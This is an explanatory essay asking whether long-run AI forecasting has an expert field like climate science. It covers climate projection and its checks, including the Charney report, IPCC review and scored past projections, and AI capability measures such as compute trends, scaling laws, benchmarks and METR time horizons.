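# Is There an Expert Field for Long-Run AI Forecasting, as Climate Science Is for Climate?

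## The question and the terms it needs

Long-run AI forecasting is the attempt to predict, years or decades ahead, when very powerful artificial intelligence will exist and how it will affect the economy and society. Anyone who wants to know how warm the planet may be in 2100 can turn to climate science, a discipline with its own measurements, models and professionals. The question is whether long-run AI forecasting has a comparable body of experts.

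In the September 2021 essay *AI Timelines*, Holden Karnofsky wrote that forecasts of transformative AI concern topics that "simply have no 'field' of experts devoted to studying them". Karnofsky was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), a grant-making organisation that had produced many of the technical reports then available on when powerful AI might arrive. He still drew on those reports to estimate a more than 10% chance of "transformative AI" by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100.

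His reason was that the work draws on many disciplines. Judging whether AI systems are becoming more capable takes knowledge of AI and its history. Comparing them with brains takes neuroscience, and comparing their abilities with those of animals takes ethology, the study of animal behaviour. Estimating the cost of training a future system means fitting curves to the costs of past ones. Forecasting from very little information, such as the number of years, researchers and dollars that have gone into AI so far, takes philosophy and probability theory. Growth economists and economic historians can judge whether the world economy could grow explosively, by more than 30% a year. Historians can check whether earlier AI researchers promised too much.

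No single training covers that list, and Karnofsky concluded that no obvious job or credential makes a person an expert on when transformative AI might arrive. He objected in particular to relying on AI researchers alone, which he compared to leaving climate forecasts to solar or oil companies. He also doubted that the subject is suited to being an academic field, but he argued against waiting for one before acting.

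Experts in existing fields can vet parts of a long-run AI forecast. Open Philanthropy sent its report on training costs to machine-learning researchers, its report on explosive growth to economists, and its report on minimal-information estimates to academics who work on uncertainty and probability. But Karnofsky found no profession that takes responsibility for the whole forecast, with members who criticise one another's work until some consensus forms.

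He wrote five years ago, and he had a stake in the question because his organisation chose grants partly on the basis of these forecasts. Others have since described a similar gap. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and wrote that there are no established methods for making such judgements well. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) called the infrastructure of AI forecasting immature in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a synthesis of other people's work published by RAND, an American policy research organisation. Language models wrote most of its prose, and the researchers checked it.

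The Glossary of Meteorology's entry *Climatology* separates descriptive climatology, which records weather and averages it over periods such as 30 years, from scientific climatology, which studies what controls the climate and why it changes. Here climatology means climate science as a whole, including the people who model air, ocean and land together, because that wider sense is the one that matters for forecasting. Karnofsky pointed out in a companion essay, *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, that climatologists forecast trends in greenhouse gas emissions and use them to forecast temperature. Someone who only extended the recent temperature record would predict lower temperatures for 2100.

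### Names for very powerful AI

A timeline is a forecast of when an AI milestone will arrive, usually given as probabilities spread over years. Timelines differ partly because they are about different milestones.

Transformative AI is a milestone defined by its consequences. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since that leaves a great deal to judgement, he added a more detailed version, which AI could satisfy in any of three ways:

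- It could do, without human help, all the work of the scientists who develop some other technology, and that technology then drives a transition on this scale.
- It could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of total wages, at roughly the cost of human workers.
- It could itself be the main driver of the transition, for instance as surveillance or autonomous weapons.

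A system could therefore count as transformative while lacking many human abilities. The bar is still very high, and readers often underestimate it. Luke Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who come across the definition misunderstand it, perhaps partly because they have heard so much about a "4th industrial revolution".

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is a term from surveys of AI researchers. Grace and colleagues told respondents that HLMI exists when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked respondents to ignore work in which being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury. The instructions ended, "Think feasibility, not adoption," so HLMI would exist even if employers had hardly begun to use such machines.

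The same researchers define full automation of labour as the point at which every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. The instruction about feasibility applies here too. The combined answers gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and full automation of labour a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later. By definition the two milestones should nearly coincide, because a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job made up of those tasks.

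Katja Grace's first survey of this kind, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), had already found a similar gap, and Karnofsky took it as a sign that the researchers were not thinking very hard about the questions. Grace and colleagues are less sure. They note that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption, and that people who answered on full automation had first considered specific jobs such as surgeon and truck driver. Some respondents may also have thought of occupations as only physical work, or may have estimated when automation would be adopted despite the instruction not to. That last mistake is easy to make. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, which the survey's wording rules out.

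The labels also change meaning from one study to the next. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that told one group of respondents HLMI stood for *human-level* machine intelligence. Under that definition, machines had to beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, which is a weaker requirement than beating workers at every task. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no standard definition, so a date for AGI means little unless the forecaster defines the term.

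### Capability, deployment and social change

People who use the competing labels may be forecasting any of three events, which Sarma and colleagues distinguish. The first is when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. The second is when it is deployed in widely used products and workflows. The third is when it starts to change society, with effects that show at scale in productivity, employment, security or the balance of power between states.

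They give an example of what happens when forecasters mix these up. A computer scientist predicts AGI by 2030, and an economist predicts no major effect on employment until 2045. They seem to be fifteen years apart, but they could both be right, because the computer scientist is predicting when a capability will arrive and the economist is predicting when it will affect the labour market.

One person can give different dates for an AI capability and for the revenue it brings. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told an interviewer that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses" in a data centre could exist within one to two years. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, reports that he was much less certain when trillions of dollars in revenue would follow. He thought it might take another year or two, or even five,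 although he doubted it would take that long. The distinction mattered to him because a company that bought computing power expecting revenue to arrive with the capability could go bankrupt if it was wrong by a single year.

Matching dates can also mislead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are generalists with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. The survey of AI researchers also gives 2047 for HLMI, but HLMI is a different event. The Institute asked about a system that is on sale, beats a 90th-percentile professional at 90% or more of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. HLMI includes physical work and must be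 cheaper than people, but need not be on sale. The Institute's dates are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median panellist in each group gave an 80% chance.

Transformative AI fits awkwardly into the scheme. It is defined by a change in society, but people who publish timelines for it generally forecast the year someone develops the system. An observer might not be able to confirm that a system qualified until long afterwards, when its effects had occurred.

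Sorting forecasts by target removes some of the disagreement about dates, but much remains. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay published in Asterisk in 2025, two groups with opposed views agreed to define "strong AGI" as systems that learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as top humans, and then compared expectations. The three writers from the AI 2027 group gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. The other two, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, did not expect it any time soon. They also question the line between capability and deployment. They see strong AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment, which developers can reach only through feedback from real-world use, so there may be no finished capability in a laboratory whose arrival forecasters could date. If they are right, even a forecaster who cares only about capability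 has to forecast deployment.

### Five tests of a forecasting field

Five tests make the comparison with climate science more definite, because "field" is a loose word. They are a working standard, based on the practice of weather and climate forecasters and on the gaps that AI forecasters report in their own work. A subject can pass some of the tests and fail others.

1. Shared measurements. People who disagree about the future need to agree on how to describe the present. Demographers can count the world's population and extend the trend, whereas Karnofsky could find no scale of AI "impressiveness" that experts would not fiercely dispute.
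2. Models that can be wrong. A model should turn stated inputs into numbers that later observations could contradict, and somebody should then make the comparison. Sarma and colleagues want influential models of AI progress to face the kind of adversarial scrutiny that climate models face.
3. Experts chosen for forecasting skill. Knowing a subject and predicting it well are separate abilities. Grace and colleagues say of their own respondents that they are experts in AI research and not in AI forecasting.
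4. Scored records. Forecasters should commit themselves to probabilities on questions with clear outcomes, and the results should be open to anyone who wants to know whom to trust.
5. Institutions independent of what they forecast. A company that sells AI gains or loses by what people expect of it. Sarma and colleagues accordingly argue that forecasting institutions should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

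Scored records depend on two ideas that weather forecasters worked out. One is calibration, the match between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster says 80%, the event happens about 80% of the time. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, gave an example of poor calibration from a series of 85 rain forecasts. It rained on only half of the occasions when the stated chance was 80% or more.

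The Brier score for a yes-or-no event is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster's overall score is the average of these, and lower is better. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* shows that a forecaster who is always certain and right scores 0, one who is always certain and wrong scores 1, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

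Brier's formula counts the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately and adds them, so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice as large as those now common for such events. The scores given here are halved to match current usage. Calibration alone is not enough, as one set of ten forecasts shows. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.21 without distinguishing wet periods from dry ones. The actual forecasts scored better, at about 0.10, because the forecasters had some idea of when it would rain.

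Weather forecasters can check their forecasts against hundreds of outcomes a year, but a timeline for transformative AI concerns one event that may be decades away. If no such AI exists at the end of 2036, a person who gave it a 10% chance of existing by then will have a Brier score (squared error) of 0.01, and a person who gave it 40% will have a score of 0.16. That single outcome will not show which of them was well calibrated. Climate scientists cannot wait for the outcome either, because their projections run to 2100.

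## How climate science makes and checks projections decades ahead

Because their projections reach decades ahead, climate scientists break them into steps and test many of the steps separately. They start by assuming a path for emissions. Then they work out how much carbon dioxide (CO2) and other greenhouse gas the air will hold, how much extra energy those gases will keep on Earth, and how much the surface will warm. A projection is therefore a conditional forecast of the warming that would follow if emissions took the assumed path.

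### From emissions to temperature

An emissions scenario is one internally consistent path for emissions and land use. Researchers produce scenarios with integrated assessment models, computer models of how population, economic growth, technology costs and climate policy shape the energy system. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes seven scenarios for the current round of climate modelling. Governments roll back existing climate policies in the High scenario, keep 2025 policies without adding any in the Medium scenario, and cut emissions fast enough in the Very Low scenario to bring warming back to 1.5°C by 2100 after a temporary overshoot.

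Only part of the CO2 that people emit stays in the air, so modellers next convert emissions into concentrations. Charney, Arakawa and colleagues (1979), in *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, an assessment for the US National Academy of Sciences, reported that fossil fuels released about 78 billion tons of carbon between 1958 and 1979, but the carbon in the atmosphere grew by only about 42 billion tons because oceans and plants absorbed the rest. Modellers used to give every climate model the same concentrations for a given scenario. In the new round, most runs will start from emissions, and models that can simulate the carbon cycle will calculate their own concentrations. The range of projected temperatures will then include uncertainty about how much carbon the oceans and plants will absorb.

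A higher concentration changes the planet's energy balance. Radiative forcing measures that change in watts per square metre, averaged over the globe, before the surface has had time to warm. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published a short formula for CO2 in its 2001 report, *The Scientific Basis*:

ΔF = 5.35 × ln(C / C₀)

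Here ΔF is the forcing, C₀ the starting concentration and C the new one. The constant 5.35 comes from detailed calculations of how radiation passes through the atmosphere. Because the formula uses a logarithm, every doubling of the concentration adds the same forcing, whether from 280 to 560 parts per million or from 560 to 1,120. The formula gives a forcing of 2.07 watts per square metre for the rise from about 278 parts per million in 1750 to 410 in 2019, while the IPCC's more detailed estimate is 2.16. The formula becomes less accurate at extreme concentrations. Etminan and colleagues (2016) calculated a forcing about 10% higher than it gives at 2,000 parts per million.

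The last step is the response of the climate. Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues (2021), in *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity*, a chapter of the IPCC's most recent full assessment, summarise it in one equation:

ΔN = ΔF + αΔT

ΔN is the remaining imbalance between incoming and outgoing energy, and ΔT is the change in surface temperature. The feedback parameter α is negative, because a warmer planet sends more energy back to space. Warming continues until that extra loss cancels the forcing and ΔN returns to zero.

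### Doubling carbon dioxide, worked through

The formula gives 5.35 × ln 2, or about 3.7 watts per square metre, for doubled CO2. If temperature were the only thing that changed, each degree of warming would send about 3.2 more watts per square metre out to space, and the planet would settle about 1.2°C warmer.

Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting snow and ice uncover darker surfaces that absorb more sunlight. Changes in clouds probably add to the warming as well. Together, these feedbacks reduce the extra energy Earth loses to space to about 1.25 watts per square metre for each degree of warming. Each watt per square metre of forcing therefore causes about 0.8°C of warming, so the 3.7 watts per square metre from doubling carbon dioxide cause roughly 3°C.

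The IPCC's current estimates are close to these round numbers. Forster and colleagues put the forcing from doubled CO2 at 3.93 watts per square metre, give or take 0.47. Their figure is higher than 3.7 mainly because it includes adjustments in clouds, water vapour and air temperature that happen before the surface warms. Their best estimate of the eventual warming, called equilibrium climate sensitivity, is 3°C.

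The feedbacks are much harder to estimate than the forcing. Forster and colleagues put α between −1.81 and −0.51 using studies of individual processes alone. Dividing the forcing by each end of that range gives warming of about 2°C to nearly 8°C. They narrow the estimate by also using the warming measured since the nineteenth century and evidence about ancient climates.

The planet would take centuries to reach the full 3°C, because the ocean warms slowly. The transient climate response is a more useful number for this century. It is the warming when CO2 has doubled after rising by 1% a year for about 70 years, and the best estimate is 1.8°C.

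Real scenarios include other gases and air pollution as well as CO2, so researchers need a model to turn them into temperatures. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran the new scenarios through FaIR, a simple climate model that fits in one equation set what larger models calculate in detail. He used 841 versions of it, which he had from a set adjusted to match the IPCC's estimate of sensitivity and the observed warming. Four of the seven scenarios gave these results:

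| Scenario | Total CO2 emitted, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming in 2100 above 1850–1900 | 5–95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very Low | 310 | 1.6°C | 1.1–2.5°C |
| Medium-to-Low | 1,757 | 2.3°C | 1.7–3.3°C |
| Medium | 2,814 | 2.9°C | 2.2–3.9°C |
| High | 3,820 | 3.3°C | 2.6–4.4°C |

The ranges cover uncertainty about how the climate responds. They contain nothing about which scenario people will follow.

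### Why climate reaches further ahead than weather

Climate scientists can make projections for 2100, even though weather forecasters cannot say much about a particular day more than about two weeks ahead, because the two tasks differ. A weather forecaster starts from the measured state of the atmosphere and tries to follow the exact path it will take. Small errors in the measurements grow until the forecast is no better than a guess based on the time of year.

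Climate scientists ask how averages will change when conditions change. We can predict that July in London will be warmer than January because the northern hemisphere will receive more sunlight, even though nobody can forecast the weather there on 14 July next year. Extra CO2 also changes the amount of energy in the system, so the average temperature has to respond, whatever the weather does from day to day.

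Modellers use this difference by running the same scenario several times from slightly different starting states. Van Vuuren and colleagues ask for at least five runs of each scenario where possible. The response to the emissions is common to all the runs, but they differ in which years are hot or wet. The spread among them measures natural variability.

Averaging works only over long enough periods. Natural swings can hide the warming trend for a decade, so a climate projection is of little use for forecasting next year and is hard to check soon after publication. Averaging also works only for quantities that can be averaged over time, so it can't be used to forecast a single date such as the arrival of transformative AI.

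### Hindcasts and common experiments

The largest climate models divide the air and ocean into a three-dimensional grid and calculate how energy, water and momentum move between cells. Many clouds are smaller than a cell, so modellers represent them with approximate formulas with adjustable settings.

The standard first check is a hindcast, in which modellers run the model over a past period and compare the results with what happened. They already know what happened, though, and may have consulted the same records when adjusting the model's cloud settings, so a good match with the twentieth century is weaker evidence than it looks.

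Much older climates are a harder test because they lie far outside the conditions of the past century. Modellers have simulated the coldest part of the last ice age, when CO2 was at 190 parts per million, and warm periods millions of years ago. Forster and colleagues found that some models with a sensitivity above 5°C or below 2°C match these past climates less well than models in between.

Researchers also compare models with one another. The World Climate Research Programme organises the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which modelling groups around the world run the same experiments. In one, they abruptly quadruple CO2. In others, they simulate the period since 1850 or follow a shared emissions scenario. Because the inputs are the same, differences in the results come from the models, and researchers can trace them to particular processes. For example, clouds account for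 about 70% of the disagreement between models over equilibrium sensitivity.

Comparing models can also reveal a problem they share. On average, models in the sixth round of CMIP had a higher sensitivity than those in the fifth, and several were above the range that other evidence supports. Forster and colleagues traced the increase in some models to changes in clouds outside the tropics. Modelers had made these changes so that the clouds would look more like satellite observations, which improved that part of the models but made their overall sensitivity less believable.

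The IPCC weighed the new climate models against observed temperatures, ancient climates and studies of individual processes, rather than simply averaging the models' results and reporting more warming. This evidence from outside the models allowed it to arrive at a narrower range than the models gave. Agreement among the models would not have been enough, since modelling groups borrow code and ideas from one another.

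### How 17 old projections turned out

Projections published before the warming happened are a better test than hindcasts. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) examined 17 projections of global average temperature published between 1970 and 2001. It compared each with observations from its publication date until 2017 or the end of the projection, whichever came first. A projection passed if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero.

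Ten of the 17 passed. Four had too much warming and three had too little.

A projection can fail this test because the model has the physics wrong or because its users assumed the wrong emissions. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, gave the example of early modellers who assumed 450 parts per million of CO2 by 2020, well above the real figure. Even a perfect model would have projected the wrong temperature from that assumption.

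Hausfather and colleagues therefore ran a second test, on the amount of warming per unit of forcing:

implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

The test compares the warming per unit of forcing in each projection, using the forcing its modellers assumed, with the same ratio in the real world, using the forcing that occurred. Multiplying the ratio by 3.7, the forcing from doubled CO2 in watts per square metre, converts it to degrees of warming for doubled CO2. Of the 17 projections, 14 passed.

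The best-known case is the climate model that James Hansen's group at NASA published in 1988. The group described Scenario B as perhaps the most plausible of its three scenarios. It projected about 54% more warming than occurred. Its forcing also grew about 27% faster than in reality, mostly because the group expected more methane and halocarbons, a family of industrial gases. Adjusting for that difference (1.54 ÷ 1.27) leaves the model roughly a fifth too sensitive to forcing, which is within the margin of error.

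Adjusting for emissions can also expose a lucky result. J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection matched the observed temperatures very well but failed the second test. Like several others from the 1970s, it assumed that the atmosphere adjusts to new forcing at once, without the delay the ocean causes, and so made the climate too responsive. It also left out every influence except CO2, which made the forcing too weak and roughly cancelled the first error.

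Hausfather and colleagues also scored each projection against a forecast of no change. A perfect match scored 1, and a projection that did worse than no change scored below 0. The average was 0.69 on both tests. No change was a reasonable baseline in 1970, when the world seemed to have been cooling for decades and extending the recent trend would have got the direction wrong.

The record is good, with some qualifications. Three of the 17 projections came from Hansen's 1988 model, so the 17 are not all independent. Short periods leave wide margins of error. For example, the 2001 projection's score on the temperature test could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.98. The results cover only global average temperature. Climate scientists did the scoring, and one works at the NASA institute that produced the Hansen models, but they published their data and code for others to check.

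The adjustment is fair because the modellers had published their assumed concentrations along with their temperatures, and Hausfather and colleagues included only projections with both. Without those published assumptions, it could become a way of excusing bad forecasts after the event. AI forecasters could be scored in the same way if they stated, for example, how much computing power they expected and how much progress should follow from it, but a forecast that gives only a date for AGI could not be adjusted.

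### The sensitivity estimate, 1979 and now

The 1979 assessment known as the Charney report is an early example of experts agreeing on a number that others could later check. The White House science office had asked the National Academy of Sciences for an independent judgement on CO2 and climate. Nine scientists met for five days at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, under the meteorologist Jule Charney, and reviewed the few models that existed then.

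They took a rise in CO2 as given and asked only how the climate would respond, because they did not consider themselves competent to project the future of human society. By their own figures, the date at which CO2 would double depended heavily on fossil fuel use. It would double by about 2030 if use kept growing by 4% a year, but not until well into the twenty-second century if use stayed constant.

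The more realistic models projected between 2°C and 3.5°C of warming for doubled CO2. The group searched for neglected effects that might cancel the warming and found none large enough. It estimated that the most probable warming was near 3°C, with a "probable error" of 1.5°C either way, a wider range than the models gave.

| | Charney and colleagues, 1979 | Forster and colleagues, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
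| Forcing from doubled CO2 (watts per square metre) | About 4, within 25% | 3.93 ± 0.47 |
| Best estimate of sensitivity | Near 3°C | 3°C |
| Range | 1.5–4.5°C | Likely 2.5–4°C; very likely 2–5°C |

The best estimate of climate sensitivity has not changed in 42 years. The likely range is now half as wide as Charney's, while the very likely range is the same width as Charney's but half a degree higher. The ranges are hard to compare directly because the 1979 summary gave no percentage for its probable error. Scientists now have much stronger evidence for their estimates, including satellite measurements of clouds and a longer temperature record, but they still cannot rule out a sensitivity above 5°C.

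Warming since 1979 fits the estimate. *40 years ago scientists predicted climate change and hey they were right*, published in The Conversation, reports that CO2 rose about 21% over the 40 years to 2019 and temperatures rose about 0.66°C, which would correspond to roughly 2.5°C for a doubling of CO2. This check is rough because it ignores the warming still to come as the ocean heats up, and it leaves out methane, which adds warming, and particle pollution, which reduces it.

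The group was also right to worry about the ocean. They suspected that other researchers had seriously underestimated how much heat the deeper water could absorb, and warned that this might delay warming by decades. According to Forster and colleagues, the ocean has absorbed 91% of the extra energy the planet has gained.

### How the IPCC reviews and words its findings

Charney's group did its work in one summer. The IPCC makes the same kind of judgement through a regular procedure. Scientists nominated by governments and observer organisations assess the published literature and write each chapter together, and the IPCC does no research of its own. The chapter on sensitivity had two coordinating lead authors, ten lead authors and dozens of contributors, from countries including China, Japan, France and the United States.

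Outside experts comment on a first draft. The authors revise it, and experts and governments comment on the second draft. The authors must respond to the comments, and separate review editors check that they have dealt with them properly. Government delegates then approve a short Summary for Policymakers line by line, with scientists present to keep it consistent with the chapters. The sensitivity chapter had three review editors. Its second draft was dated 2 March 2020, and the finished chapter appeared in 2021.

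Governments therefore influence the summary and the timetable, but not the detailed findings. Carbon Brief's *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science* reports that scientists were already drafting the next set of reports while countries had still not agreed when to publish them. Modelling groups had to plan their runs without a fixed deadline.

The IPCC also assigns probability ranges to ordinary words. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. A separate scale, from very low to very high confidence, describes how good the evidence is and how much experts agree. Forecasters need both scales because they can reach the same probability from strong or weak evidence.

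The IPCC's estimate of climate sensitivity uses both the likelihood and the confidence scales. In one chapter of its 2021 report, the IPCC replaced a plain statement of the very likely range, 2°C to 5°C, with wording that gave high confidence to the lower end and only medium confidence to the upper end. Readers planning for the worst case can therefore see that the upper limit is less certain.

Fixed probabilities make statements easier to compare and, in principle, to score. But no one will ever be able to measure the true climate sensitivity directly on a set date, so a Brier score cannot show whether the IPCC's 90% range was well calibrated. Confidence in that range has to come from the separate lines of evidence and the success of earlier projections.

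### Where the projections are weak

Climate scientists assume future emissions rather than predict them. Van Vuuren and colleagues attach no probabilities to their seven scenarios, and they call plausibility "a subjective judgment". They object to other researchers' attempts to assign probabilities to future emissions because this requires choices on which the community does not agree. They also assume that climate change does no damage to the economies in their scenarios, an assumption that is least realistic for the High scenario.

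Assumptions about emissions can matter as much as the physics. The highest scenario in the previous round, SSP5-8.5, had CO2 emissions of about 126 billion tonnes a year in 2100, compared with 55 billion in the new High scenario. Van Vuuren and colleagues now consider the older level implausible, given cheaper renewable energy, climate policies and recent emissions. When Hausfather ran both scenarios through the same climate model, warming in 2100 fell from 4.7°C to 3.3°C, a difference due entirely to the change in scenario. He attributes part of the gap between the old scenario and the current path to real progress, but most of it to the old scenario never having been very likely.

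The process is also slow. Work on the previous scenarios began with data up to 2015, and the final climate runs came around 2020, when several of the projected years had already passed.

A timeline for transformative AI has to account for more than a climate projection does. Karnofsky had to allow for investment, regulation and everything else that could speed up or slow down AI development when he made his estimates. The equivalent in climate science would be a single probability distribution for the temperature in 2100 across all possible policies, which the IPCC's projections do not provide.

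Climate projections are less reliable for individual regions than for the global average, and models agree least on the local detail that a city needs to plan its drains. In 1979 Charney and colleagues could not predict where rainfall and temperature would change most. Modern models do better, and regional changes often follow global temperature fairly closely. But natural variability is larger in a single region than across the globe, and models still give different results for the local effects of air pollution and changes in land use.

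In climate research, the closest counterpart to forecasts of AI's effects on society is estimates of economic damage, and these are disputed. Forster and colleagues note that each step from emissions to social effects adds its own uncertainty. Economists disagree about whether a hotter year lowers output once or also slows later growth. A one-time loss of half a per cent stays small, but if growth is half a percentage point lower every year, the economy is about 30% smaller after 75 years. The IPCC's 2022 report on impacts concluded that the published estimates didn't support a robust range, because they varied too much and their methods were too hard to compare.

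## The measurements and models behind forecasts of AI capability

AI forecasters can measure what developers put into a system, chiefly computing power, and test what the finished system does. Predicting the test results from those inputs is harder. Climate scientists use the physics of Earth's energy budget to estimate temperature from CO2 concentration. Nobody has worked out a comparable theory for AI, so forecasters rely on curves fitted to data from earlier systems.

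### Computing power and efficiency

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a language model, researchers estimate it as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. By this estimate, training OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, used about 3 × 10²³ operations. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, found that the compute used to train notable systems had doubled about every six months since around 2010.

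Compute is the steadiest measurement in AI forecasting because chips have to be built and paid for. Sarma and colleagues count it among the few inputs with predictive value. But leading companies have largely stopped publishing the size of their models, so outsiders have to infer the total compute used. That total also combines different kinds of training, so it is a poorer guide to ability than it was when developers mostly trained models to predict text.

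Developers also learn to get the same result from fewer operations. Using models from 2012 to 2023, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute required to predict text with a given accuracy had halved about every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen months. Forecasters multiply this gain in efficiency by the growth in compute to get the growth in "effective compute". If compute doubles every six months and efficiency every eight, they grow 4-fold and 2.8-fold in a year, so effective compute grows about 11-fold.

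Researchers don't observe efficiency directly. They infer it from the improvement that extra compute cannot explain, and their estimates depend on the test they use. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, adds that some better methods may work only in very large training runs. In that case, the trends in compute and efficiency are not separate, and efficiency would improve more slowly if compute stopped growing.

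### What scaling laws predict

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size and its training data. As a language model reads a text, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that really came next. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and arrived at this equation:

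L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain however large the model became, since nobody can predict text perfectly. For the team's model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the equation gives a loss of about 1.94. Using ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens, which takes 100 times the compute, would lower the loss to 1.81. The typical probability the model assigns to the correct token would rise from about 14% to 16%.

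The scaling law resembles the formula for the radiative forcing of CO2. Both relate a measurable input to an intermediate quantity that changes smoothly and with diminishing returns. The climate calculation then converts forcing to temperature, but the scaling law has no similar step for converting loss to useful work.

One reason is that small changes in accuracy can greatly change how often a system completes a long task. If a job takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 37% of such jobs, and one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will finish about 90%. The loss is also an average over all kinds of text, most of which has nothing to do with the job, so it would barely change if a model acquired a rare and valuable skill.

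Developers also improve models in ways the equation leaves out. One is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes gains in coding and mathematics to this method, which works best where a computer can check the answer. Even a very capable system is economically useful only if it costs less than the alternative and an employer can trust its work. A developer may therefore know the next model's loss before training it without knowing which jobs the model will be able to do.

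### Benchmarks and combined indices

Inputs alone don't show how capable AI systems are, so forecasters also test the systems. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release: the best models score near the maximum, and the test can no longer distinguish between them. Questions also leak into training data, so a high score may reflect memorized answers. Some test makers keep their questions secret or replace them every month, but this makes old and new results harder to compare.

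AI does not acquire skills in the order people do. Karnofsky pointed out that computers played superhuman chess long before they could reliably tell dogs from cats in photographs. Forecasters therefore cannot predict when AI will reach doctoral level just by tracking its progress through school exams.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The method estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as enough other models link those tests. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software benchmarks alone, Fable led Astra by 167 to 164.

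An index of this kind takes longer to saturate, because Epoch can add harder tests as models master the old ones. But an increase from 150 to 160 does not correspond to any particular amount of work, and no score marks the arrival of transformative AI. Models with high scores can also do disappointing work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks that Epoch's own staff do. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

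### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures AI capability in human working time, a unit that people can interpret. It introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Karnofsky imagined something like it in 2021, suggesting that AI might master everything a person can do in one second, then everything a person can do in ten, and so on. He thought such a progression could be confusing to forecast from.

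METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve, which can be written as:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the horizon, and b controls how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is 50%. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. Those two figures imply a b of about 0.8 and a success rate of about 26% on eight-hour tasks. The curve averages over quite different tasks. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes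 to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

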